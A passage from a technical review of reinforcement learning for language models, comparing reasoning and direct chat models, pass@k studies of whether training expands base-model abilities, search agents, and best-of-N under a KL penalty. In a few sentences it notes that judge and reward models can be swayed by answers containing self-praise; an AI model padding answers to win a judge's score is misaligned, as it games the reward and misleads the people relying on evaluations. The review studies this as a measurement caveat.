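| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative Writing v3 | 84.2 → 80.9 | 60.9 → 65.7 | 83.6 → 84.3 | 72.6 → 75.6 |
| PopQA | 24.5 → 30.3 | 24.4 → 22.8 | 31.8 → 34.0 | 21.9 → 22.5 |
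| MMLU-Redux | 61.2 → 61.7 | 72.8 → 67.3 | 71.7 → 70.0 | 73.1 → 71.5 |
| IFBench | 17.7 → 15.6 | 19.7 → 21.8 | 21.1 → 22.1 | 17.0 → 20.1 |
| MATH-500 | 18.8 → 19.4 | 65.0 → 64.4 | 50.6 → 45.2 | 65.8 → 65.0 |
| ZebraLogic | 5.9 → 7.0 | 7.3 → 6.7 | 8.8 → 10.8 | 8.5 → 7.4 |

Reasoning improved creative writing in three of the four pairs, but it also lowered the MMLU-Redux score in three, by 5.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B. Bhaskar and colleagues did not expect large gains on tests of knowledge, because reinforcement learning mostly refines what a model already does and is unlikely to teach it new facts.

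The mathematics results are more surprising, since written reasoning usually helps there. In three pairs, the two models scored within a point of each other, and the reasoning version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 5.4 points below the standard RLHF version. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute this to a reward model trained mostly on general chat. The reasoning traces are also short, while hard mathematics problems often take thousands of tokens.

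The same limits may apply to ZebraLogic. Each of the eight models solved fewer than 11% of its puzzles, even though writing out the steps should help a solver combine the many clues about, for example, who lives in which house. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had solved 13.3% before any of this training.

TPO didn't improve performance on mathematics much either. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the direct model got 77.6% right after four rounds. The TPO models got 78.2% and 78.5% with the generic thought prompt and 70.6% with the specific one. Only 2.2% of the training instructions involved mathematics.

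### Reasoning models trained on mathematics

Reasoning alone does not make a model good at chat. Bhaskar and colleagues tested four open models trained to reason mainly about mathematics. DeepSeek's two R1-Distill models and OpenThinker2 learned by imitation, and SimpleRL-Zoo by reinforcement learning. The table compares them with ordinary instruct models of the same size.

| Model | Reasons first | Chat average |
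|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Yes | 6.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | No | 10.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Yes | −2.4 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo (Qwen2.5-7B) | Yes | 16.3 |
| OpenThinker2-7B | Yes | 27.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No | 23.1 |

Three of the four models did worse than the instruct model from the same family. OpenThinker2 did better overall but scored lower on WildBench, at 15.8 against 22.2. A model can gain skill in mathematics without getting worse at chat, but developers can't assume that the skill will carry over to chat.

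SimpleRL-Zoo is the most useful comparison because it started from the same Qwen base model as one of the zero runs. The direct model in that run, trained on chat requests without reasoning traces, scored 23.5, seven points higher than SimpleRL-Zoo. Training on chat requests seems to matter more than learning to reason on other kinds of requests.

### A second matched comparison

Wang and colleagues, who turned rankings into rewards, also trained each policy with and without a reasoning trace. They used the same warm-start examples and prompts as the RLMT experiments, but their own reward models. GPT-5 made the final judgments. The table shows some of their results, again with the direct score first. Their WildBench scores run from 0 to 100.

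| Starting model and reward | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench | MMLU-Redux | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, warm start only | 23.7 → 27.4 | 44.5 → 46.6 | 50.4 → 55.4 | 36.4 → 38.8 |
| with a scalar reward model (8B) | 30.1 → 33.2 | 47.2 → 49.8 | 51.4 → 52.7 | 40.2 → 42.0 |
| with anchors and eight votes (8B) | 34.8 → 41.3 | 55.8 → 59.8 | 56.2 → 56.9 | 46.8 → 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, warm start only | 25.6 → 27.1 | 46.2 → 44.6 | 62.7 → 60.3 | 47.8 → 45.6 |
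| with a scalar reward model (3B) | 26.8 → 27.8 | 46.0 → 46.6 | 59.1 → 58.2 | 48.8 → 46.8 |
| with anchors and eight votes (3B) | 33.8 → 35.8 | 50.6 → 52.4 | 67.6 → 63.4 | 52.8 → 52.6 |

For Llama, the reasoning version scored 2.6 to 6.5 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 with all 14 reward setups. This supports the RLMT result well, since the research group, reward models and judge were all different.

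But the lead averaged 3.7 points across the 14 setups, the same as after the warm start. Bhaskar and colleagues, starting from the same model, saw their AlpacaEval lead grow from 1 point to 13. The growth may depend on the reward model, but the two groups also used different judges and ways of choosing a checkpoint, so the experiments don't establish the cause.

Reasoning made little difference to Qwen's chat performance. On AlpacaEval, the reasoning version led by an average of about one point across seven reward setups, but the direct version won in two of them. On MMLU-Redux, the direct version won in all seven, by 0.9 to 6.4 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that the direct version had also learned some reasoning, because the warm-start data already contained a lot of it within ordinary chat answers.

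### Judges and people

Nearly all of the evidence for better chat performance comes from judge models, which may share preferences with the reward model. Adjustments for length and style correct for only some of these shared preferences, and they don't target habits such as self-praise.

Bhaskar and colleagues ran a small test with human raters. They drew 50 random prompts from WildBench and collected answers from the reasoning and direct versions of Llama-3.1-8B and from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The raters ranked the three answers to each prompt without knowing which model had written them. They placed the reasoning version above the direct version for 62% of the prompts.

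With only 50 prompts, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 48% to 76%, so the result is consistent with either a strong preference for reasoning or no preference. The same share among 200 prompts would give an interval of about 55% to 69%, which would exclude a tie.

The raters also disagreed with the judge about the larger model. On the full WildBench, the judge scored the direct 8B model far above the 70B model, 33.2 to 16.3. The raters preferred the 70B model's answer to the direct 8B model's for 60% of the prompts, even though the 70B model's answers were often very short. That figure is just as uncertain, but it raises the possibility that preference training improved the 8B model more by the judge's standards than by people's. The raters did prefer the reasoning model's answer to the 70B model's for 60% of the prompts.

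In 2025, Bhaskar and colleagues compared the RLMT version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with two commercial models, GPT-4o (2024) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025). These comparisons rely on the same judges and are now dated.

| Model | WildBench | AlpacaEval 2 | ArenaHardV2 | Creative Writing v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, RLMT | 50.4 | 58.7 | 22.9 | 84.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, direct GRPO | 42.0 | 45.6 | 19.9 | 83.6 |
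| GPT-4o | 46.2 | 56.5 | 32.1 | 77.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.8 | 58.1 | 39.3 | 90.3 |

The 8-billion-parameter model narrowly beat both commercial models on WildBench and AlpacaEval 2, but was far behind on ArenaHardV2, which includes a lot of mathematics and programming. Developers have long since replaced both commercial models with much stronger ones. The table shows that preference training can greatly improve a small model's results on this type of test, but not that the small model matched the commercial ones in general, even in 2025.

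### The cost of the trace, and larger models

The reasoning model writes about 260 more tokens per prompt than its counterpart that answers directly. For a 650-token answer, the trace adds 40% to the text the model generates, and the user has to wait for the whole trace before the answer begins. Bhaskar and colleagues consider this worthwhile, since chat needs far shorter traces than mathematics. They did not give the direct model the same budget, for example by letting it write a draft and then revise it, so their results don't show how much of the benefit comes from planning and how much from generating more text.

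All the models in these matched comparisons have 7 or 8 billion parameters. Bhaskar and colleagues lacked the computing power for anything larger, and *Thinking LLMs* also leaves larger models to future work. Larger models might make better plans but also need them less. The pilot study in *R2-Write* included larger models and found that reasoning raised writing scores by only about 1%, though those models had not been trained with RLMT.

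### Direct models that reason anyway

The direct model in these comparisons has no separate reasoning trace, but it can still reason in its answer. *Thinking LLMs* acknowledges that its own direct model had already learned to work through problems step by step. If reinforcement learning encourages this habit, the comparison is between two models that both reason.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, found strong evidence of this in mathematics. They used Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without a reasoning trace. The software switches reasoning off by inserting an empty trace before the answer. Zhu and colleagues kept reasoning off while training the models with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers.

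On 90 competition problems, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 17% to 43%. Its answers grew from about 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and words and phrases that signal second thoughts, such as "wait", became ten times as common. The model seemed to be reasoning in its answers as it normally did in its traces.

To test whether this explained the gain, they compared the model's activations, the internal numbers that pass from layer to layer, with reasoning on and off. They found eight directions in each layer that captured much of the difference. They then reset the trained model's activations along those directions to the untrained model's values while it solved the problems again. Accuracy fell from 41% to 24%, compared with 19% for the untrained model in the same test, so the reset removed 75% of the gain. Resetting eight directions chosen for how much the activations varied along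 them removed 22%, and resetting eight random directions removed none.

GRPO may cause this shift because, among answers to the same problem, the correct ones looked slightly more like the model's usual reasoning than the wrong ones. Reinforcing correct answers also reinforces that style. A single training step moved the activations towards the reasoning mode, but not when Zhu and colleagues shuffled the advantages within each group.

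Other studies describe similar behaviour. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) reports that six models often wrote out their reasoning before the answer even with their reasoning mode switched off. They did so least on true-or-false questions and most on open-ended tasks, the kind that RLMT uses. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026) describes AutoThink, a model trained with a higher reward for correct answers without a reasoning trace. On the 2024 AIME, its answers without a trace still averaged 10,845 tokens, compared with 11,976 in its reasoning mode.

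In the RLMT experiments, the models trained to answer directly are built on Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5, which have no separate reasoning mode. The reward model scores everything these models write, so it could penalise visible self-correction that a correctness check would ignore.

The direct models' chat answers show little sign of leaked reasoning. During GRPO, the answers of the direct and reasoning versions of Llama-3.1-8B grew by almost the same amount. If the direct version had started to include a plan of about 200 words, its answers should have grown more than the reasoning version's.

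In mathematics, leakage is more plausible. The table shows MATH-500 scores before and after GRPO.

| Starting model | Direct | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.0 → 18.8 | 18.8 → 19.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.8 → 65.0 | 63.0 → 64.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 28.8 → 50.6 | 40.6 → 45.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 54.0 → 65.8 | 62.6 → 65.0 |

The reasoning version led in all four pairs after the warm start, but the direct version then caught up with or overtook it during GRPO. The direct models may have learned to show more of their working, or they may only have recovered skills they lost in the warm start. Reading their solutions from before and after GRPO and counting the intermediate steps would help distinguish these explanations.

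The comparison is still useful to a developer despite leakage, because the practical choice is between a model with a separate trace and one without. Leakage matters more when asking whether reasoning itself improves answers. If the direct counterparts also reason, the reasoning models' leads in these experiments understate the value of reasoning.

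## Whether reinforcement learning reaches answers the base model cannot: evidence from checkable tasks

A reasoning model that answers better on average than a direct one may have learned to reach new answers, or it may only write more often the answers that the starting model could already have written. Researchers have mostly studied this question in mathematics, programming and puzzles, where a program can search thousands of sampled answers for a correct one.

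### What "cannot" means

Saying that a model cannot solve a problem may mean that it fails in one try, in k tries, or in any practical number of tries. Ordinary accuracy measures a single try. For k tries, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Unlike best-of-N, pass@k doesn't depend on a reward model picking out the right answer.

If each try succeeds independently with probability p, then

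pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent try, the chance that 256 tries all fail is 0.99^256, or about 8%. Its pass@256, the chance that at least one try succeeds, is therefore about 92%.

| Solve rate per try | k = 8 | k = 64 | k = 256 | k = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.7% | 47% | 92% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6.2% | 23% | 64% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 9.7% |

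Nobody knows p in advance, so researchers draw n samples, count the c correct ones and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. If two of eight samples are correct, 15 of the 70 possible sets of four contain no correct answer, so the estimate for pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 79%.

No test can directly show that a model cannot solve a problem in any feasible number of tries. A model that solves a problem 1.2% of the time still has about a 5% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so 256 failures rule out only higher solve rates. Allowing unlimited tries makes the question trivial, because a language model gives every token some probability and would eventually write any answer, as would a program that picked tokens at random.

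### Letting the base model write its steps

The result also depends on whether the base model is allowed to reason before it answers. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, has a fixed number of layers. But each token it writes gives it another pass through those layers, and later passes can use what it wrote earlier.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves that, under standard conjectures in complexity theory, transformers that answer at once can't simulate some simple machines with a fixed number of states. For example, they can't track which of five cups hides a ball through an arbitrarily long series of swaps. A slightly modified transformer can do this if it writes a number of intermediate steps proportional to the length of the input. If the number of steps can grow as any polynomial in the input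 length, such transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The proofs concern what a transformer could compute with suitable parameters, not whether training would find those parameters.

A base model could therefore fail at every feasible k when it answers directly, yet succeed when it writes out its steps. If we compared a trained reasoning model with a base model that answers directly, we would attribute to reinforcement learning an ability that comes from the written steps, so both models need the same chance to reason before answering.

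### More tries for the base model

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave the base and RLVR-trained models the same prompt, up to 16,384 tokens per answer and up to 1,024 tries per problem. In mathematics, they compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families with versions trained with RLVR.

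The models trained with reinforcement learning did better in a single try. As the number of tries, k, rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up on every benchmark and then overtook them. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, the base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 points at k = 128. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming and in mathematics problems with images. Most of the starting models in those two areas had already learned to follow instructions.

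A made-up example with two problems shows how accuracy can rise while pass@k falls. Suppose training raises the solve rate on one problem from 10% to 80% and lowers it on the other from 2% to 0%. Average single-try accuracy rises from 6% to 40%, but average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

To follow this change over time, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition problems from Omni-MATH. The table shows its scores on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH-500.

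| GRPO steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Most of the gain in accuracy came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 barely changed. Further training raised accuracy on Omni-MATH by about 3 points but lowered pass@256 by more than 4. In the early scores, the base model doesn't clearly overtake the trained one, and on MATH-500 the trained model was briefly a point ahead. With another algorithm, Reinforce++, the trained model stayed slightly ahead of the base model at k = 256 on all three sets of problems. The evidence that training lowers pass@256 is therefore strongest for long runs.

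Only part of the loss comes from less varied outputs. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, the same as in RLMT, left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. Sampling 32 outputs per prompt during training instead of 8 raised pass@k slightly.

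A model is also more likely to guess the right answer when k is large. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 tries about 64% of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model had written at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 such problems it solved on GSM8K, and for five of six on the 2024 AIME, leaving out one unclear case. Guessing can't explain the programming results, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

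The base model also solved nearly every problem that the trained model solved. The trained 7B model solved 19 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME at least once, and its base model solved all of those and four more. In a listed range of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and its starting model solved 19 of those.

Yue and colleagues attribute this to the source of the training samples. There are so many possible texts that a model finds rewarded ones only because pretraining makes sensible texts likely. Outputs far from what the base model usually writes are mostly nonsense and get no reward, so training reinforces solutions the base model was already fairly likely to write.

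Distillation, where a model learns to imitate a stronger one, doesn't have this restriction. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained on R1's outputs, had a pass@k well above its base model's at every k. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can add new reasoning patterns, while the RLVR runs they tested mainly made existing ones more likely.

### Finishing, reliability and reach

A trained model can also score higher because it finishes its answer before it runs out of tokens. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) separated this effect from others in 20 released models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The models they were trained from already wrote long reasoning traces, unlike the base models in most of the earlier mathematics tests.

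Yang divides the change in single-try accuracy into finishing, reliability and reach. Finishing is the part that comes from completing more answers within the limit. Reliability is the part that comes from being right more often once an answer is complete. Suppose the starting model completes 60% of its answers and half of those are right, for an accuracy of 30%. After training, it completes 90% and 60% of those are right, for an accuracy of 54%. Then

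- finishing contributes (0.90 − 0.60) × 0.60 = 18 points, and
- reliability contributes 0.60 × (0.60 − 0.50) = 6 points.

Reach measures the accuracy gained on problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight tries, counting only problems where it completed all eight. If a set of 100 problems has 5 of these and the trained model solves them 40% of the time, they add 2 points to its accuracy. But eight tries can miss a solution by chance, so Yang subtracts the same quantity with the models reversed. If the trained model failed all eight tries on 4 problems that the starting model solves 25% of the time, this subtracts 1 point and leaves a net reach of 1 point. The finishing and reliability terms cover the rest of the change in accuracy.

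With limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, whether the models finished their responses accounted for 82% of the change in accuracy. Given more tokens, the starting models often caught up with the trained ones. On problems where training had helped at the 4,000-token limit, the trained models scored 68% and the starting models 44%, but the starting models reached 80% when the limit was raised to about 64,000 tokens. On problems where training had helped at the 8,000-token limit, raising the limit to about 64,000 improved the starting models' score from 38% to 59%, close to the trained models' 65%.

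Reliability on physics problems rose in all sixteen of the models whose starting models usually finished within the limit used in training. The trained models seemed to carry out familiar steps more dependably. Language models compared correct and incorrect solutions to 40 problems and found 26 steps that explained why the trained model had succeeded. The starting model had written every one of these steps in some of its other attempts.

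Net reach was at most 2.1 points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had appeared to solve, and drew more samples for 121 of them, with the following results.

| Result | Problems |
|---|---|
| The starting model solved it in 56 more tries | 87 |
| The difference disappeared when both models answered again | 22 |
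| The answers differed only in form | 9 |
| The trained model had a genuinely new solution | 3 |

Reading the other 23 turned up two more genuine solutions, for a total of 5 out of 144, or 3.5%.

Eight tries are too few to establish that a model can't solve a problem, since a model that solves it 31% of the time still fails all eight tries about 5% of the time. Using so few tries makes it easier for a problem to count as beyond the starting model, so it doesn't explain the low reach. The requirement that the starting model complete all eight answers is more of a concern. Between a tenth and a third of the gain came from problems that the starting model never got right but sometimes left unfinished, and Yang counts that gain as finishing or reliability rather than reach.

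The result also doesn't show that reinforcement learning would add as little to a base model. Most of the starting models had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning, and that training can expand the range of problems a model solves before reinforcement learning begins.

### Longer training

Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training could take a model beyond the abilities it started with. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems in areas such as mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. They periodically replaced the reference policy with a recent copy of the model so that the KL penalty wouldn't keep pulling the model back toward its original state.

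Single-try accuracy rose by 14.7 points in mathematics and 54.8 on logic puzzles. The trained model also outperformed the starting model across a wide range of pass@k tests, and solved some tasks that the starting model failed on every try. The gains at large k tended to be greatest where the starting model was weakest.

Yang tested ProRL v2, a later version trained for 3,000 steps. On physics problems, with answers limited to the model's training length of about 8,000 tokens, the whole gain came from finishing answers within the limit. Even so, this model supplied two of the five genuinely new physics solutions. If Yang had counted problems with unfinished answers as unsolved, the model's net reach would have been 6.7 points, far more than any other model's. Yang's tests didn't include logic puzzles, where *ProRL* reports its largest gains, so they don't contradict that result.

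### New skills from old ones

On ordinary benchmarks, nobody knows exactly what a model learned during pretraining. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, avoided part of this problem by inventing a task. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of characters and gave them meaningless names. For example, func_16 removes repeated neighbouring characters, so "aab" becomes "ab", and func_15 puts each character in angle quotes. Applying func_16 and then func_15 to "aab" gives «a»«b», but the reverse order gives «a»«a»«b».

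Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned the individual functions. It produced worked examples with each function's definition in the prompt, then trained on those examples with the definitions removed, so it had to remember what each name meant. In the second stage, it trained with GRPO on combinations of two functions, with a reward only for the correct final string. The test used functions that had not appeared in the second stage.

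Reinforcement learning on problems that combined at most two functions raised the model's accuracy from 5% to about 30% on combinations of three functions, and from 1% to 15% on combinations of four. Reinforcement learning on single functions left accuracy on combinations of three or more close to zero. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions to two-function problems reached only 2.6% on combinations of three.

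On combinations of five functions, the trained model's lead over the starting model also grew with more tries, from 4 points at k = 1 to about 25 points at k = 1,024. On problems with one or two functions, the lead shrank as k grew, as it did in Yue and colleagues' experiments. Yuan and colleagues argue that a benchmark that mixes easy and hard problems can therefore hide a new skill.

A more modest explanation is that reinforcement learning may have partly restored a general ability that Llama already had. The starting model had just been fine-tuned on single functions, and in over half of its answers to three-function problems, it ignored the combination and dealt with only one function.

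Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) raise a similar objection in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, and answer it by training a small transformer from scratch. Their task uses rules for rewriting strings of letters. For example, if the rules allow "dff" to become "b", "ae" to become "c", and "bc" to become "a", the model can reduce "dffae" to "bae", then "bc", then "a". During pretraining, the model saw only steps that applied one rule at a time, forwards or backwards.

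In the reinforcement learning stage, the model had to reduce a long string to a given letter within 256 tokens. The reward depended only on the format and the final letter. Some problems were too long to solve within the limit by applying one rule at a time, so the model needed shortcuts, such as going directly from "bae" to "a".

With 1,024 tries per problem, the pretrained model solved 10 of the 16 problems whose ordinary solution fitted the limit, 3 of the 16 whose solution was one step too long, 1 of the 16 whose solution was two steps too long, and none of the 32 harder problems. After GRPO, the model could solve problems from these hardest groups within 16 tries.

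Because the researchers knew all the rules, they could check every step. At first, successful solutions mostly applied one rule at a time. Shortcuts that combined several steps began to spread after about 5,000 training iterations and became more common than single steps by about 12,500. Most of the shortcuts were valid, and the model reused them on later problems.

Fine-tuning on the model's own successful solutions improved faster than GRPO at first but then levelled off, and it produced many more invalid shortcuts. Abdulsalam and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two methods treat failures. Fine-tuning copies every step of a successful solution, including any invalid ones. GRPO compares successes and failures for the same problem, so it makes a type of step less likely if it appears more often in the failures.

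They found a similar result with Qwen3-4B, a much larger pretrained model, on simplifying logic circuits. They first trained it on examples to remove one gate at a time. It then rarely solved circuits that were too long for this method, even with 1,024 tries. After GRPO, with 16 tries per circuit, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits in each of four increasingly difficult groups. It also learned to simplify "X or (Y exclusive-or Y)" to "X", since Y exclusive-or Y is always false, although this step was neither shown nor required in training. It used the step correctly in seven of nine test circuits.

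In both tasks, the token limit makes the problems difficult. With more tokens, the starting models might have solved many of them one step at a time, and Yang's method would count much of the gain as finishing the answer. The shortcuts are still better evidence of something new than shorter answers alone would be, because the small model's pretraining data contained no shortcuts.

### Help from a teacher

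With a checkable reward, GRPO learns from a problem only if its group of outputs includes both successes and failures. With a solve rate of p and G outputs, the chance of that is

1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G.

For groups of eight, this is about 57% when p is 10%, but only 0.8% when p is 0.1%.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used a teacher model to produce the missing successes. The study used five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and ran a three-step procedure three times.

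1. The model tries each training problem 256 times, which shows which problems it solves easily, rarely or never.
2. A teacher model writes solutions to between 20 and 43 problems that the model solves rarely or not at all, and the model fine-tunes on them.
3. GRPO trains the model on a range of problems chosen to include some it can already solve and some near or beyond its limit.

Curriculum training raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models on two years of AIME problems and MATH-500, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Across the five models, there were 538 cases in which the starting model failed to solve a problem in 256 tries. The curriculum-trained models solved 226 of these but failed in 38 cases where the starting model had succeeded, for a total of 350 unsolved cases.

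This result shows that a little distillation combined with reinforcement learning can let a model solve problems it couldn't solve before. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone produced the gain, because distillation can add new solutions on its own and the comparison didn't include models trained only on the teacher's examples.

The starting scores are another reason for doubt. In this test, Qwen3-8B solved none of the 2025 AIME problems in one try and 12.2% within 256 tries. The same model scored 67.3% in the *R2-Write* pilot study with its reasoning switched on. A tight limit on answer length or a different prompt could explain the low score. If so, part of the improvement may come from the model finishing more answers.

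Yang had less success trying to give Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking knowledge it lacked, which was how to set up physics problems that it almost never solved. The methods included hints in the prompt and complete solutions from a teacher. Each changed the model's behaviour during training, but none that Yang could evaluate did better on new problems than reinforcement learning alone. The runs lasted at most 60 updates, so they are weak evidence about longer training.

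### Agents that search

An agent works on a task over several rounds, taking an action and reading the result before it chooses the next. Sampling more answers can't always make up for too few rounds. For example, an agent that has to find the nationality of a film's director must first look up who the director was. Unless it can already name the director, one search per attempt isn't enough, however many attempts it makes.

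Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, therefore use pass@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds when each try allows up to T rounds. They trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to use a search tool, one with GRPO and the other by imitation of worked examples, both on the same 200 questions. The table shows how many of 100 test questions of each type the models solved at least once in 64 tries, with up to five rounds of search when the tool was available.

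| Task | Starting model | Imitation | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On questions where the second search depends on the first, the starting model scored 36.3% in a single try and the GRPO model scored 33.5%. The GRPO model moved ahead at around four tries, and its lead was largest at 64. Zhai and colleagues take this as evidence that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent could do.

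The lead of four questions is too small to support this conclusion. The GRPO model solved five questions that the starting model didn't, and failed one that the starting model solved. If each of these six differences were equally likely to favour either model, a split at least this uneven would occur 22% of the time. In mathematics, which the training didn't include, the GRPO model gained three problems and lost three, so this many differences can arise without any real expansion in what the model can solve.

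The comparison with imitation provides stronger evidence. On the dependent searches, the GRPO model solved nine questions that the imitation model didn't, while the imitation model solved only one that the GRPO model didn't. By the same calculation, chance would produce a split this uneven about 2% of the time.

Zhai and colleagues also describe the change as a shift towards strategies the starting model already used. Both models gained little from more than two rounds of search, and training mainly improved how the model used what it found. The researchers formally define an expansion as solving a problem the starting model couldn't solve in any number of tries, but 64 failed tries can't establish that the starting model would never succeed.

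### Why the results differ

One difference is whether the model already has the skills it needs to combine. Yuan and colleagues tested their string models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver writes an arithmetic expression that equals a target number. A model that had learned the basic Countdown skills solved 17% of three-number puzzles before reinforcement learning on combined string functions and 35% afterward. A model with the same string training but without the basic Countdown skills failed completely.

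How the model learned those skills also matters. Abdulsalam and colleagues varied how often the pretraining data contained several reductions in a row. When such sequences were rare, valid shortcuts never became common during reinforcement learning, even if the data contained as many reductions overall. The small model apparently needed practice at continuing a reduction before it could learn to compress one.

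The second difference is whether the model ever samples a success. The string and grammar experiments included problems that the starting model could sometimes solve, and what it learned from them helped with harder ones. The curriculum relied on a teacher to provide the first successes. In Yang's experiment, which had no such path to harder problems, training repeatedly on 60 hard physics problems raised the solve rate on those problems from 10% to 28%, but the model didn't improve on the other hard problems.

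Difficulty matters because a test can't show improvement on problems the base model already solves. With 256 tries, Qwen2.5-7B solved 96.2% of MATH-500, so training could have added at most 3.8 points there. Yuan and colleagues suggest that such problems also give a model little reason to learn a new skill. But easy problems can't fully explain the results of Yue and colleagues. On Omni-MATH, the base model failed almost a third of the problems in all 256 tries, and training still reduced the number it could solve.

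Success on very hard problems doesn't answer the question either, because it doesn't show what a system's base model could have sampled. AI systems settled many open mathematical problems in 2026. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most discussed as settled within six months.

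## The same question when quality is judged by preference

Calculating pass@k requires a rule for deciding whether an answer is right, and an essay or a meal plan has no correct version to check against. A better measure for such tasks is the number of answers the starting model has to write before the best of them is as good as one answer from the trained model. Bhatnagar (2026) calls this number the exchange rate in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*

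### Best-of-N as a yardstick

In best-of-N, a model writes N answers and a picker, usually a reward model, keeps the one it scores highest. For scores on a continuous scale, *The Best of N Worlds* (Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) uses max@k, the expected highest score among k samples. When every score is 0 or 1, max@k equals pass@k. For the four meal plans with 2, 5, 8 and 13 points, max@1 is the mean, 7. Max@2 is 10, the average score of the better plan in a random pair, and max@4 is 13, the score of the best plan.

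As the model writes more answers, the highest score among them can rise but never fall. It can rise merely because a new answer contains more self-praise, so a judge other than the reward model that picks the answer has to assess the result.

The picker also limits what extra samples can achieve. Suppose one meal plan in ten is excellent. Sixteen samples will include at least one excellent plan 81% of the time, so a perfect picker would succeed that often. Suppose instead that the picker accepts 90% of the excellent plans and 20% of the others, then chooses at random among those it accepted. Its choice will be excellent only about a third of the time, however many plans the model writes. A poor best-of-N result can therefore mean that the starting model wrote nothing good or that the picker failed to choose a good answer.

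### What the KL penalty allows

Best-of-N is a natural yardstick because, as Bagirov and colleagues note, under some assumptions it approaches the best possible policy under a KL penalty. That policy has an exact formula. For one prompt, RLMT with a penalty maximises

Σ π(z,y|x) · [ r(x,y) − β · log( π(z,y|x) / π_ref(z,y|x) ) ],

where the sum runs over all traces z and answers y. Define a new distribution by multiplying each output's starting probability by exp(r/β):

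π*(z,y|x) = π_ref(z,y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x).

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this equation for r and substituting the result turns the objective into

β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is largest when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum. In their survey of RLHF, Liu and colleagues give the same formula for answers without a reasoning trace.

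The score depends only on the answer, so summing over traces gives

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x).

Here π_ref(y|x) is the starting model's total chance of reaching answer y through any trace. The optimal policy therefore only reweights answers that the starting model could already give. Summing over answers instead gives the new probability of a trace:

π*(z|x) = π_ref(z|x) · E[ exp( r(x,y)/β ) ] / Z(x),

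with the average taken over the answers that the starting model writes after that trace.

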